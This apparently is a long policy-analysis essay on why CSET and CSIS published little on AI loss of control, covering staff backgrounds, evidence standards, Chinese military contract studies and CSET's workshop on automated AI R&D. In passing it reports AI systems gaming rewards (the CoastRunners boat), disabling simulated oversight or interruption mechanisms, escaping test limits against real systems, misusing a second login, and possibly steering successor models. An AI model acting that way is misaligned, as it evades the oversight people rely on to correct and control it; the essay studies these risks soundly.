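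Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. Among them, 45 percent put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16 percent put it in the same range. Together, these 61 percent are about 34 people, fewer than a third of everyone who took the survey. The foreword to the survey report still refers to "a majority of respondents".

Even with these weaknesses, the survey is a reason to distinguish what officials worry about from what they ask for. IST noted that respondents strongly supported mandatory rules in the anonymous survey, but that this hadn't led to broad public calls for them. Respondents also said that the government had no process for acting on a warning sign of loss of control. Without one, officials may worry a great deal and still have nothing specific to request from a think tank. The survey can't show whether officials felt the same in 2019, when the technology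 was far weaker.

The survey closed just before events that might have changed the answers. Starting in late July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed that AI models had broken out of their intended limits during tests and acted against real computer systems. In August, the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. These officials had a specific incident to investigate and the authority to do so, much as the Commerce Department had with chip exports in 2018.

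## Who worked at the centers

Many of the people at CSET and CSIS who advised officials had recently been officials themselves. The first eight people in the table are CSET's founding team, as Open Philanthropy listed it in its 2019 grant summary. The last two have directed CSIS's AI program.

| Person | Role | Main post before joining | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | CSET, founding director | Director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) | Economics, research for intelligence agencies |
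| Dewey Murdick | CSET, data science | Director of science analytics, Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | Data science |
| William Hannas | CSET, lead analyst | China science and technology analyst, CIA | Chinese language and technology |
| Helen Toner | CSET, strategy | Senior research analyst, Open Philanthropy | AI policy |
| Ben Buchanan | CSET, faculty fellow | Assistant teaching professor, Georgetown | Cybersecurity |
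| Tessa Baker | CSET, operations | Senior principal, Gartner | Business research |
| Jamie Baker | CSET, distinguished fellow | Chief judge, US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces | National security law |
| Michael Sulmeyer | CSET, senior fellow | Director of Harvard's Cyber Security Project | Cyber policy |
| Gregory Allen | CSIS, founding director | Director of strategy and policy, Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Military use of AI |
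| Aalok Mehta | CSIS, director since November 2025 | Responsible AI policy lead, Google | Technology policy |

Five of CSET's eight founders had worked for an intelligence agency, the Pentagon or the armed forces. Murdick had been at IARPA before Matheny hired him, and Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon before he went to Harvard. Only Hannas and Toner had a background in China, and only Matheny and Toner had worked for organizations concerned with AI catastrophe.

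Mehta, a director at CSIS, had worked more closely with frontier AI than Allen had. According to CSIS, he oversaw domestic policy at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, and his work at Google included policy on testing AI systems. He had also worked at the White House, the Federal Communications Commission and the House of Representatives, and his doctorate was on AI competition between the United States and China. CSIS said that under him the center would study how the United States could lead in AI, how AI would affect workers, and how to govern it during global competition. Competition was therefore high on the agenda even under a director from OpenAI, but he arrived too late to have influenced anything CSIS wrote before the end of 2025.

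### CSET's staff in 2020

A larger sample comes from LittleSis' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University*. LittleSis, a website that tracks connections between powerful people and institutions, saved CSET's whole staff page from around mid-2020, with biographies of 57 people, including some fellows with full-time jobs elsewhere. One person can appear in several rows of the count below.

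| Background | People |
|---|---|
| China or the Chinese language | 11 |
| Intelligence agencies | 9 |
| The Pentagon or the armed forces, but no intelligence agency | 7 |
| Data science, software or machine learning | 8 |
| Law degree | 7 |
| AI safety, or an organization focused on advanced AI | 9 |

Some biographies are hard to sort, so another reader might change a few of these numbers by one or two. The last row is a generous count of nine people. Only Tim Rudner, a doctoral student at Oxford and a non-resident fellow, had a biography that named AI safety as a research subject. The other eight are Matheny, Toner, and six people with ties to Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, OpenAI or DeepMind. OpenAI and DeepMind were then the best-known companies trying to build AGI, but people could work on policy there without studying safety.

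Even so, about one in six people at CSET had some tie to AI safety, as many as had worked for intelligence agencies. Well under a tenth of CSET's early papers were about safety. If people simply wrote about what they knew, CSET should have published more on it.

### How a background can steer an agenda

People tend to choose questions they know how to answer. *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET's 2021 study of AI in the Chinese military, had three authors with complementary skills for that subject. Ben Murphy had spent 14 years at the CIA, partly as a linguist. Jennifer Melot was a software engineer who had worked on language technology for the government, and Ryan Fedasiuk had written about missile defense and arms transfers.

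CSET had fewer people who could study how AI models behave. In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an 80,000 Hours interview, Toner said that CSET still wanted to hire someone with deep knowledge of machine learning. In the meantime, it asked two outside fellows at leading AI laboratories whether its staff were making "any silly mistakes".

Contacts in government also mattered. CSET's distinguished fellows included Stephanie O'Sullivan and Sue Gordon, who had consecutively held the second-highest post in US intelligence. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that conversations with policymakers determined many of CSET's topics, and that in 2019 many of those conversations were about competition with China. When she testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that year, the commissioners sent her their questions in advance, and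 these matched CSET's existing work so well that she took her answers from her colleagues' draft reports.

Staff who came from the Pentagon and the CIA probably studied questions that their former colleagues wanted answered, so it is hard to separate the effect of staff backgrounds on the centers' choice of topics from the effect of government demand.

The jobs people hope to get next can also affect what they write. CSET wanted its research fellows to move into government later. Matheny himself went from CSET to leading White House policy on technology and national security, and then to running the RAND Corporation, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Toner advised anyone interested in the field to take an online course in machine learning and then "marinate in the national security world". She recommended learning about military history, current operations and cybersecurity.

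But some people left for AI companies. Jack Clark, a non-resident fellow at CSET, had been OpenAI's policy director and co-founded Anthropic (CSET, *Jack Clark*). A good paper on loss of control might have helped someone who wanted a similar career.

Analysts also have a reputation to protect. Toner recalled in 2025, on Nathan Labenz's podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, that people in "Polite Society", and even serious machine learning researchers, didn't discuss AGI when OpenAI's founders set out to build it a decade earlier. In 2019 she said Washington had "a healthy skepticism" about machines that could reason generally. An analyst who warned officials about such machines risked seeming naive, and officials might then have trusted the analyst's next paper on chips less.

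Toner considered how her public statements might affect her career, at least on China. When Wiblin asked about her tweets supporting the Hong Kong protests, she said she thought about how much to censor herself. She thought someone who wanted to spend a lot of time working with Chinese experts would probably have to censor themselves more, but she didn't expect such work to be a large part of her own career. She also expected her nine months in Beijing to make it harder to get an American security clearance. She didn't say that writing about loss of control would hurt her career in a similar way, so the argument about reputation is plausible but mostly an inference.

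### Leaders who knew the arguments

Matheny had ties to people who worried about AI catastrophe a decade before CSET was founded. From 2009 to 2010, he was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival. While he ran IARPA, he returned to the institute to discuss AI safety and existential risk with its researchers, who had been advising his agency on such risks.

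In 2016 Jason Matheny gave a talk, *Government-driven science and technology*, at a conference for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI catastrophe. After he founded CSET, he lectured on its approach to AI and US national security at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

An official would not have learned most of this from CSET's biography *Jason Matheny*, which lists "Oxford University" among his former employers without naming the institute. It lists Princeton just as briefly, so the omission may not have been an attempt to hide anything.

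Toner told ChinaTalk that she was "from the AI safety community". She is on the board of GovAI, the governance research group she was affiliated with while in Beijing. So CSET's director and its director of strategy both knew the arguments about losing control of AI.

In Georgetown University's 2019 *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, CSET's founding director explained why he wasn't focusing on loss of control of AI. He said that people should worry less about how powerful AI systems were than about how fragile they were. He didn't think existing systems would lead to Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and thought they were more likely to produce "digital Flubber", named after the hard-to-control bouncing goo in a Disney comedy.

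Matheny included accidents in CSET's plans. One of its three research streams was about how competing countries could avoid "technological accidents and strategic miscalculation", and the other two covered national competitiveness and flows of talent and knowledge. CSET's later work on AI accidents fits this plan, although the center published far more on the other two subjects.

Wiblin asked Toner whether she or others at CSET thought about machines that learn to reason generally and act in new situations as people do. She replied that this was "not something that I consider in my day job", though it was interesting to read about on weekends. She said CSET wanted to help with decisions coming up soon, so the subject wasn't really its field.

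These statements are the best evidence so far that CSET's leaders considered the more distant risk and set it aside. Toner's statement is especially useful because many of her listeners were worried about AI catastrophe, so she had little reason to play down her interest. But neither said the risk would stay remote. Matheny was talking about the AI of 2019, and Toner about what would help officials in the near term.

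Other staff with similar backgrounds also worked on CSET's usual subjects. Carrick Flynn had been the founding assistant director of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. His CSET profile lists five publications, four about export controls or chips and one about measuring military advantages in data. Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked at OpenAI and the same Oxford center, studied talent. Michael Page had been OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor, and his work at CSET included a project on crowd forecasting, according to his profile there.

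Zachary Arnold co-wrote *AI Accidents*, one of CSET's main early papers on safety. He had been a lawyer specializing in project finance and environmental law.

Staff backgrounds still explain part of the pattern, since Toner co-wrote *AI Accidents* and two other early safety papers, one with Rudner. Having someone with a background in AI safety seems to have helped a lot to get safety papers written, but most people with that background wrote about other subjects.

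### "AGI-pilled"

In the autumn of 2025, Toner told ChinaTalk that "most of my team at CSET is not 'AGI-pilled.'" The AI slang describes people who are convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change almost everything. She said that CSET had done a lot of work on scaling (what happens when developers make models larger) and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but not what she called the "OMG AGI" work.

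This was a casual remark about the staff in 2025. Flynn, Page, Clark and Zwetsloot had all left by then, so a larger share of CSET's staff may have taken AGI seriously in 2020.

People can also doubt that AGI is near without dismissing loss of control. The assistant that keeps paying suppliers through a second login doesn't need to match people at most intellectual work.

Even Toner didn't start working on AI mainly because she feared losing control of it. She told Labenz that in the mid-2010s she had thought very advanced AI was plausible within a few decades and worth preparing for. She wanted to help society through a huge change, and had never thought that AI was "definitely gonna kill us". By 2025 she was still unsure how soon very advanced systems would arrive. Her background made her more interested in advanced AI than most of her colleagues were, but that doesn't mean she thought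 CSET should have made loss of control a priority.

The remark suggests that by 2025 the team's views were limiting what CSET wrote. Toner would have had little reason to hire someone to work on frontier AI if she thought the existing staff were eager to do all the work she wanted.

### Hiring or influence?

A center full of China specialists may have hired people already interested in China, or it may have led people with other interests to study China. Their biographies would look much the same either way.

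Some people were clearly interested in China before they came to the centers. Hannas and Anna Puglisi had co-written a book on Chinese industrial espionage, published in 2013, six years before CSET opened. Allen had written about China's AI strategy before he joined CSIS.

Flynn went from AI governance at Oxford to export controls at CSET. The job may have changed his interests, or he may have taken it because he already wanted to work on export controls. Toner moved closer to the security field while at CSET. Georgetown University lists her as having a master's degree in security studies, which she was about to start when she spoke to Wiblin in 2019. The degree was useful for her job, though she may have wanted it anyway.

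Project proposals would be better evidence than biographies. Toner said that research fellows developed their ideas with CSET's leaders. If fellows proposed papers on loss of control and the leaders turned them down, the leaders were the reason CSET wrote little about it. If nobody proposed any, the cause was probably whom CSET hired or who applied. In 2019, Toner described Oxford's governance center as the place for somewhat "bigger picture issues", so people who wanted to study loss of control full time may have gone there without applying to CSET.

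## What the centers counted as good evidence

Anyone at CSET who proposed a paper on loss of control would have had to say what evidence it would use. For most of its subjects, CSET used records of organizations' publications, hiring, investments and purchases.

### How a data-driven center works

According to CSET's *Data* page, the center's data scientists, software engineers, translators and survey specialists maintain nearly 60 datasets. Toner told 80,000 Hours that these include data on research papers, financial flows and job postings.

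Raw records aren't much use until someone cleans them. For example, CSET's database of over 280 million scholarly articles combines five sources, which often list the same article. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes CSET's data tools, describes in its *Documentation* of the database how software removes the duplicates. Software also has to identify which articles are about AI and recognize that "Google London" and "DeepMind" are both part of Google.

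Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) found AI articles by training a model on papers that scientists had posted to a website and tagged by subject. They then used the model to label papers in databases that lacked those tags. The model scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect and both wrongly tagged and missed papers lower the score.

CSET does something similar with job advertisements collected by the firm Lightcast. ETO's *Documentation* of PATHWISE, a workforce dataset, explains that staff trained two models to pick out jobs in AI and cybersecurity. Earlier methods, including CSET's own, had often missed cutting-edge technical jobs that didn't fit an established occupation.

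CSET also has its own translators, so its analysts can use Chinese documents that few people in Washington can read. Officials value CSET's papers partly because they are public. Toner told ChinaTalk that government reports are often classified and hard to share, while anyone can send a colleague a link to a CSET paper.

CSET discloses that about half the articles in its database have no abstract and that many Chinese papers are missing because they appear only in Chinese journals. ETO tells users to be particularly careful with results about Chinese organizations, which CSET's readers most often want to know about.

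### The Chinese military's contracts

CSET's study of Chinese military suppliers, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, September 2025), is a good example of the method. It used 2,857 contract award notices that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. Each notice names the winner and usually gives the price and up to three of the bidders.

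CSET had used such records before. For the 2021 study *Harnessed Lightning*, its researchers went through more than 66,000 procurement records from eight months of 2020, according to The Record's *China’s PLA has made extraordinary progress in procuring AI for combat*. They identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment, most of them private companies founded after 2010.

For the 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues had to decide which notices were about AI. They did this in four steps:

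1. They searched for notices containing any of a long list of Chinese keywords. The list included "neural network" and "face recognition", but also "unmanned" and "Internet of Things".
2. They checked the project titles against a larger set of keywords, some of which suggested that a project was not about AI.
3. They had a small OpenAI language model, gpt-4.1-mini, judge each notice against a written definition.
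4. If the keywords and the model agreed, they accepted the answer. If not, a person read the notice and decided.

The definition covered anything that "may involve" AI except medical systems, including data collection and hardware such as autonomous vehicles. One drone maker in the dataset won a contract for a "Ground Control Simulation System for a Certain Type of UAV". The Chinese title contains the word for "unmanned" but doesn't show that the simulator uses machine learning. So it is safest to treat the 2,857 notices as contracts that plausibly involved AI.

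The researchers then used the same model to extract the winners and prices, and checked some of the results by hand. They found 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract. They looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more, sorting them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't report being owned by the state.

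Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338 and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. But their contracts were worth only $170,000 on average, compared with about $747,000 for state-owned enterprises. State-owned enterprises received about 63 percent of the disclosed money that went to the three groups.

McFaul and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions were not under US sanctions. Officials can use this finding directly when deciding on an export license, by checking whether the buyer also supplies the Chinese military.

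The study has several limits, most of which the researchers point out. It leaves out secret contracts, so it almost certainly understates what the military buys, and the researchers don't claim that the public contracts are representative. They relied on what companies reported about their own ownership, and they think many of the nontraditional vendors have hidden or indirect ties to the state. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, has close ties to iFlytek, a company that played a key part in government surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. The researchers also didn't categorize the 1,222 organizations that won only one contract.

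A contract also doesn't show that the product works or that any soldier uses it. The notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million over two years. China's military spending is estimated at several hundred billion dollars a year, so these contracts are around a tenth of one percent of it. They aren't enough to work out how much AI adds to Chinese military power.

The report gives 1,039 notices for May to December 2023 and 1,249 for the same months of 2024, and calls this an increase of 16 percent. The increase is actually 20 percent. Any reader can catch this small mistake because the report prints both counts, which is an advantage of this kind of evidence.

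In 2026 CSET followed up with a study of what the military had asked for. Its *Summary of “China’s Military AI Wish List”* describes thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years and concludes that the military wants AI for every domain of warfare. Requests are better evidence than award notices of what a buyer hopes to get, but they don't show whether the products work.

### What evidence on loss of control existed in 2020

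In 2020, nobody could have built a dataset like this about loss of control, because there were no known cases. People who worried about the problem relied on conceptual arguments, expert surveys and some small experiments.

The best-known arguments about loss of control came from books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). One argument is that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. This is true even if survival isn't itself one of its goals. A machine that is capable enough may find a way to stop its operators from switching it off.

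Anyone can follow this reasoning and look for flaws in it. But it assumes that future machines will pursue goals consistently and be able to plan around people. In 2020 no system was capable enough to test those assumptions on.

The surveys had different problems. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352, about a fifth, replied. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run result of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. That isn't a small chance, but the question didn't cover how the bad result would come about.

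The answers also depended heavily on the wording. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. When Grace and colleagues asked instead about machines doing every occupation, the time for a 50 percent chance rose to 122 years. The two questions are about nearly the same thing, so it is hard to rely much on either number.

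The experiments were stronger evidence. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described an AI system that had learned to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, assuming it would then try to win the race. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets over and over. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

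By 2020, researchers at DeepMind had collected about 60 examples of systems exploiting badly specified goals like this. Other DeepMind researchers built a set of small grid puzzles in 2017 to test for safety problems. In one puzzle, the system could press a button that disabled the mechanism for interrupting it. Neither of the two standard learning systems they tried could solve the set satisfactorily.

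These experiments were repeatable and gave direct evidence of misalignment, but not of loss of control, because anyone could stop the boat by closing the game.

CSET has never published a checklist for evidence, so the table uses tests inferred from its work. It applies them to the evidence available in 2020 and, for comparison, to Chinese military contracts.

| Evidence | Could others check it? | Could anyone count it? | Was it about something that existed? | Could officials act on it? |
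|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual arguments | The logic, but not the assumptions | No | No | Hardly |
| Expert surveys | The answers, but not the forecasts | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Experiments with badly specified goals | Yes | Partly | Yes, in games and simulations | By funding research |
| Chinese military contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes | By checking suppliers |

The experiments are the strongest evidence of the three, and CSET explained the problem behind them in its 2021 paper on specification. But 60 examples from games and simulations don't show how often such failures happen or how likely they are to become dangerous.

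CSET could also count research on safety, as Toner and Acharya did in 2022, though even this was difficult. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that no journal or standard category defines the field, so the staff wrote their own definition. CSET researchers independently labeled 256 articles that others had already labeled, and the two sets of labels matched for 75 percent of them. The staff then trained a model to find safety research. Of the articles it tagged, 73 percent were safety research, and it found about 80 percent of the safety articles.

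CSET published results from this model anyway, with a warning that they were estimates. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported that the field was growing fast but was still "a drop in the bucket" of AI research. So the center accepted imprecise data, but it wanted to know roughly how wrong the data was. Nobody could say how wrong an estimate of the chance of losing control of an AI system would be, and counting papers about the danger doesn't help to work that out.

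### Toner's explanation

In the autumn of 2025, Toner gave ChinaTalk a reason for doing more work on frontier AI. She said there had been "a giant gulf" between the systems people could touch and test and the hypothetical concerns about AGI, but that it had narrowed in the previous two years. Researchers could now study existing systems and extrapolate to future ones, which made the topic suitable for CSET's methods.

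The change she described was real. In the boat experiment, a system chased points in a game. The newer tests that Bengio and colleagues describe came much closer to the behavior people were worried about, because models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism.

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that language models got better at predicting text in a regular way as developers used more data, more computing power and larger models. An analyst could have extended that trend a few years into the future. But the trend described how well a model predicts the next word, and nobody knew how to tell from that whether it would obey its operators.

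Toner's explanation is incomplete. In 2019 she gave a different reason for avoiding the subject, saying that CSET wanted to help with upcoming decisions. She may have believed both reasons all along, but she gave the one about evidence six years later, when she was making the case for new work.

CSET also published plenty that didn't need a dataset, such as the scenarios in *AI Accidents* by Arnold and Toner. Toner told ChinaTalk that a CSET explainer on the differences between generative AI, large language models and foundation models directly influenced an agency's choice of terms in an important policy document. Lack of data was a good reason not to publish a data brief on loss of control, but CSET could still have published an explainer in 2020 on the arguments about it, with a fair account of their weaknesses.

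The new evidence left some questions unsettled. According to CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026), participants in its 2025 workshop on automated AI R&D disagreed strongly, and the center identified what further data was needed. CSET also found in 2026 that new data may not resolve the disagreements.

### Were the forecasts about China any better?

Much of CSET's China research was important only if AI would greatly affect the balance of power. That was a forecast, as was loss of control. In 2020, nobody had seen advanced AI decide a war, make one country dominant, or escape human control.

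Toner doesn't treat the forecast as settled. She told 80,000 Hours that the shape of the competition was "pretty unclear", and that it was risky to assume that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will win everything. Almost three years after the chip controls took effect, she also said she hadn't seen very good answers on how much they had helped China's own chip industry, which was one of the main things anyone would have wanted to know before imposing them.

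Even the size of the American lead was partly guesswork. In a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Toner and her co-authors estimated that China was two to three years behind, a figure they got from Chinese investors and others in China. By September 2025, Toner thought that estimate was clearly out of date and put the gap at six to 12 months, but she stressed how hard it was to compare the models.

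CSET sometimes overstated what its data could show. In her 2026 letter, Toner wrote that the center was using Chinese contracting records "to assess what China is going to do before they do it". A request for proposals does give some advance notice of what an army will buy. But McFaul and colleagues had warned that their data didn't support broader statements about China's AI defense industry, let alone about its plans for war.

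Forecasts about China had measurable inputs. Nobody could measure the balance of power in 2035, but CSET could count chip factories, graduates, investments and contracts. It could also use such data to correct mistaken claims, as it did with the inflated estimate of China's AI spending. In 2020, nobody could have counted anything that would correct an estimate of the risk of losing control of AI in the same way.

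I find this reply only partly convincing.

 

Analysts could measure inputs to China's power, such as its supply of advanced chips, but they had to judge how much power those inputs gave it. Even with an exact count of the chips, they would have to guess what China's army could do with them. Loss of control also had some measurable inputs, such as companies' computing power and AI systems' access to power grids.

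There was a better reason to treat competition with China and loss of control differently. Analysts could study many cases of countries gaining and losing power through technology, and China's government openly said that it wanted AI for its military. They had no comparable history of machines resisting their operators. This justified more confidence in the China research, but not so large a difference in the number of papers.

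The argument about evidence is even weaker for CSIS. Allen relied on expert judgment and imagined scenarios in his work there, so the program had no methodological reason to avoid writing about loss of control.

### Waiting for data, or guessing

Waiting for data does little harm if a danger grows slowly and leaves records. Chinese military purchasing does both, so CSET lost little by publishing in September 2025 about contracts that ended in December 2024.

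The same nine months could be far too long for a study of AI. Toner described to ChinaTalk a scenario in which an automated researcher makes ten years of progress in six months. She didn't think this was the most likely future, but said it would leave no time for a government to form a commission, write a report and debate it in the next legislative session. A study that began at the start of those six months and took as long as the procurement report would come out three months after they ended. And if a system hides what it is doing, the data may look fine until it is too late to act.

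But advising a government on guesswork can also do harm. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner for 80,000 Hours, said that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. If a law were certain to prevent the catastrophe and cost 1 percent as much as the damage, its expected benefit would be 50 times its cost at the high end of that range and a tenth of its cost at the low end. An analyst who can't narrow the range can't honestly tell an official whether to support the law.

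The law could also create a new danger by concentrating power. Toner pointed out that people who worry most about losing control of AI often want only a few organizations to build it, since a small number can be regulated and can coordinate more easily. Historically, she said, giving a small group that much power has been really bad for everyone else. If the risk of losing control turned out to be tiny, the government would have accepted that danger with almost no benefit.

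Some measures make sense across most of that range. In the same interview, Toner recommended that AI companies disclose more and that the government hire more people with technical knowledge and invest in understanding why AI systems behave as they do. None of these measures requires knowing the probability of a catastrophe, and all of them would produce better evidence. Arnold and Toner had already asked for more safety research in 2021, based on trends and scenarios. CSET could have made the same case about systems that might resist their operators, without waiting for the experiments of 2025.

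## What changed after 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year senators were asking what such models might do. By 2025 CSET was writing about frontier AI, though seldom about systems that resist their operators. If the centers had written little about loss of control because they lacked evidence or an audience, their work should have changed once they had them.

### CSET and frontier AI, 2023 to 2024

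In July 2023 CSET and Google DeepMind held a workshop on how officials could anticipate and manage risks from frontier AI. CSET published the results that October as *Skating to Where the Puck Is Going*, which advised preparing for the next models as well as those already on sale.

A year later CSET published *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions. It covered how to test and restrain agents, and who is legally responsible when one does damage. In its annual report for 2025, CSET cited its "first-of-its-kind look" at agents and its early paper on AI chips as proof that it gets to subjects first.

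CSET's work on agents came much closer to the subject of loss of control than its 2021 tests of GPT-3 had. An agent with a bank login can exceed the limits set for it, so a paper on how to restrain agents is partly about keeping control of them.

Both reports came out of workshops in which CSET brought together people who understood the technology and wrote down where they agreed. This is a very different method from sorting through 2,857 contract notices. CSET could have held a similar workshop in 2020, when it already had outside fellows at leading AI laboratories. A lack of data wouldn't have prevented it, though the participants would have had much less to discuss.

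### A fourth priority

Helen Toner took over CSET in September 2025 and used the change of leadership for a strategic review, together with a new director of analysis, Cara LaPointe. In her letter for the annual report, she named four priorities for 2026:

- "doubling down" on analysis of the American and Chinese technology sectors;
- continuing to study how the United States can responsibly use AI for national security;
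- investing in Project ATLAS, which uses language models to extract information from scientific papers and builds on the Map of Science;
- "expanding" work on what progress at the frontier of AI means for security and governance.

Frontier AI was now one of CSET's main subjects, in addition to China. Toner also described the Chinese procurement study before the workshop on automated AI R&D. The frontier AI job she mentioned to ChinaTalk that autumn was one post on a staff of about fifty.

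She didn't name loss of control among the priorities either. "Security and governance" at the frontier could mean stopping a model from helping terrorists or writing disclosure rules for companies, and neither requires asking whether a model would obey its operators.

Her appointment to run CSET can't explain why it took up automated AI R&D, because the workshop took place in July, two months before she got the job. But she helped organize the workshop, and she could have proposed the subject as director of strategy.

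### When AI Builds AI

The closed-door workshop lasted a day and a half. The participants came from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and included AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. Toner, Beers and colleagues published the findings the following January in *When AI Builds AI* (2026).

Only four of the fourteen authors seem to have been working at CSET in 2025. The others included Ryan Greenblatt and Kathleen Fisher. Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, and Fisher was a former office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Saif Khan, who wrote CSET's decision tree for chip controls, was one of the organizers, but he had moved to another think tank by then. Kendrea Beers had been at CSET through the Horizon fellowship program, which Open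 Philanthropy funded.

This list partly supports the explanation based on staff backgrounds. CSET needed outsiders to write about the subject in depth, but it got them by inviting them for a day and a half, so it could overcome a shortage of specialists on staff with fairly little effort.

CSET drew five conclusions from the workshop:

1. Automated AI R&D could cause a major strategic surprise. Experts disagree about how likely that is, but the possibility "warrants preparatory action now".
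2. Frontier AI companies already use AI to speed up their own research, often with models they haven't released.
3. Experts disagree about how fast automation will go and how much it will matter, and new data may not settle the argument.
4. Better measurements would be valuable anyway.
5. Well-designed transparency measures could supply some of them. For now, outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

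#### What the participants feared

Toner and colleagues described two ways that automating AI research would make AI riskier. People at the companies would understand and check less of the research, because AI systems would do more of it and competition would push everyone to move fast. Everyone, including officials, would also have less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond.

On the first of these, several participants stressed that advanced systems might be misaligned, pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, either because of an accident in training or because someone malicious had planted them. With few people watching, such a system could use the research process to advance its own goals, perhaps by shaping the models that come after it. That would be a fairly direct path from misalignment to loss of control.

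Toner and colleagues introduced this possibility with the words "more speculatively", and wrote that it could "hypothetically" happen. They took the phrase "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" from a 2024 article by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers. So CSET described the danger plainly but attributed the description to other people. That may have been the careful communication that Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2019. It may also just have been accurate, since the participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme scenarios were and how they ranked among other harms from AI.

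They broadly agreed that an "intelligence explosion" was possible, in which AI systems would improve AI faster and faster until they were far more capable than people. In 2019 Toner had said that machines with general reasoning were interesting to read about on weekends, but in 2025 she was organizing a workshop about machines that might design their own successors.

#### Four pictures of the future

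The participants kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would go. Toner and colleagues described four.

Two of them start the same way, with AI doing a growing share of the research and speeding up the rest. What happens next depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose the first round of automation makes research 10 percent faster. If each later round adds twice as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 20, 40 and 80 percentage points, and progress soon becomes too fast for the people involved to keep up. Toner and colleagues called this the "explosion", and imagined research going 10, then 100, then 1,000 times faster. If each later round adds only half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never total more than 20 points. This is the "fizzle", in which companies automate more and more of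 the work but capabilities level off early.

In the third picture, AI gets stuck on some part of the job. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work on a new model instantly, but people need as long as before for the remaining 20 percent. The project then takes a fifth of the time, so research can go at most five times faster, however good the AI gets at its share. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

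In the last picture, an "expanding pie", researchers hand their old tasks to AI and then find that further progress requires new tasks that AI can't do yet. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

Loss of control is most likely in the explosion picture, because people would eventually understand almost none of the research. In the Amdahl and expanding-pie pictures, people remain closely involved. Which picture is right therefore matters a great deal to policymakers.

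#### Why new data may not help

People who expect slow AI progress and people who expect fast progress can each explain away evidence for the other view. In 2025, for example, frontier models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could reply that the models just needed better software tools and would then catch up quickly.

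Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can point to the growing share of research tasks that AI does. A skeptic can answer that companies first automate the easy tasks, which people can describe clearly and grade, so the growth only means that AI will reach a bottleneck sooner. If nobody has seen a bottleneck yet, there may be none, or it may not have started to matter.

I think this is the most useful argument in the paper.

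Researchers can now study existing systems and extrapolate to future ones, as Toner told ChinaTalk in autumn 2025, but two careful people can study the same system and reach opposite conclusions. CSET settled the argument over how much China spends on AI research by finding better numbers, though better numbers may not settle disagreements about future systems until it is too late for the answer to be useful.

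Even if the companies fully automated AI research, it's unclear how much would change outside them. Some participants thought that a system good enough to do AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others thought it would need a lot of new data from each field, or would have to learn by trial and error, as chemists and engineers do. If the second group is right, the effects outside the companies would come later, and governments could use the delay to act.

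#### What to measure, and what to do about it

Toner and colleagues still wanted more data. They sorted research tasks into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of a whole research program. Benchmarks existed for the lower two levels, but Toner and colleagues knew of none for the upper two. They also warned that evidence of progress on the upper levels might not appear until shortly before AI could do everything. Thomas Woodside and Toner had already explained for CSET in July 2024 that benchmarks don't reflect real working conditions.

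Toner and colleagues marked three measures as both especially valuable and especially easy to collect: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the speed at which training methods improve, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies. Researchers' impressions are a surprising choice for a center built around datasets, but the workshop itself had relied on them. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company said he had used AI to produce about a thousand environments for training future models. But Toner and colleagues also cited a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

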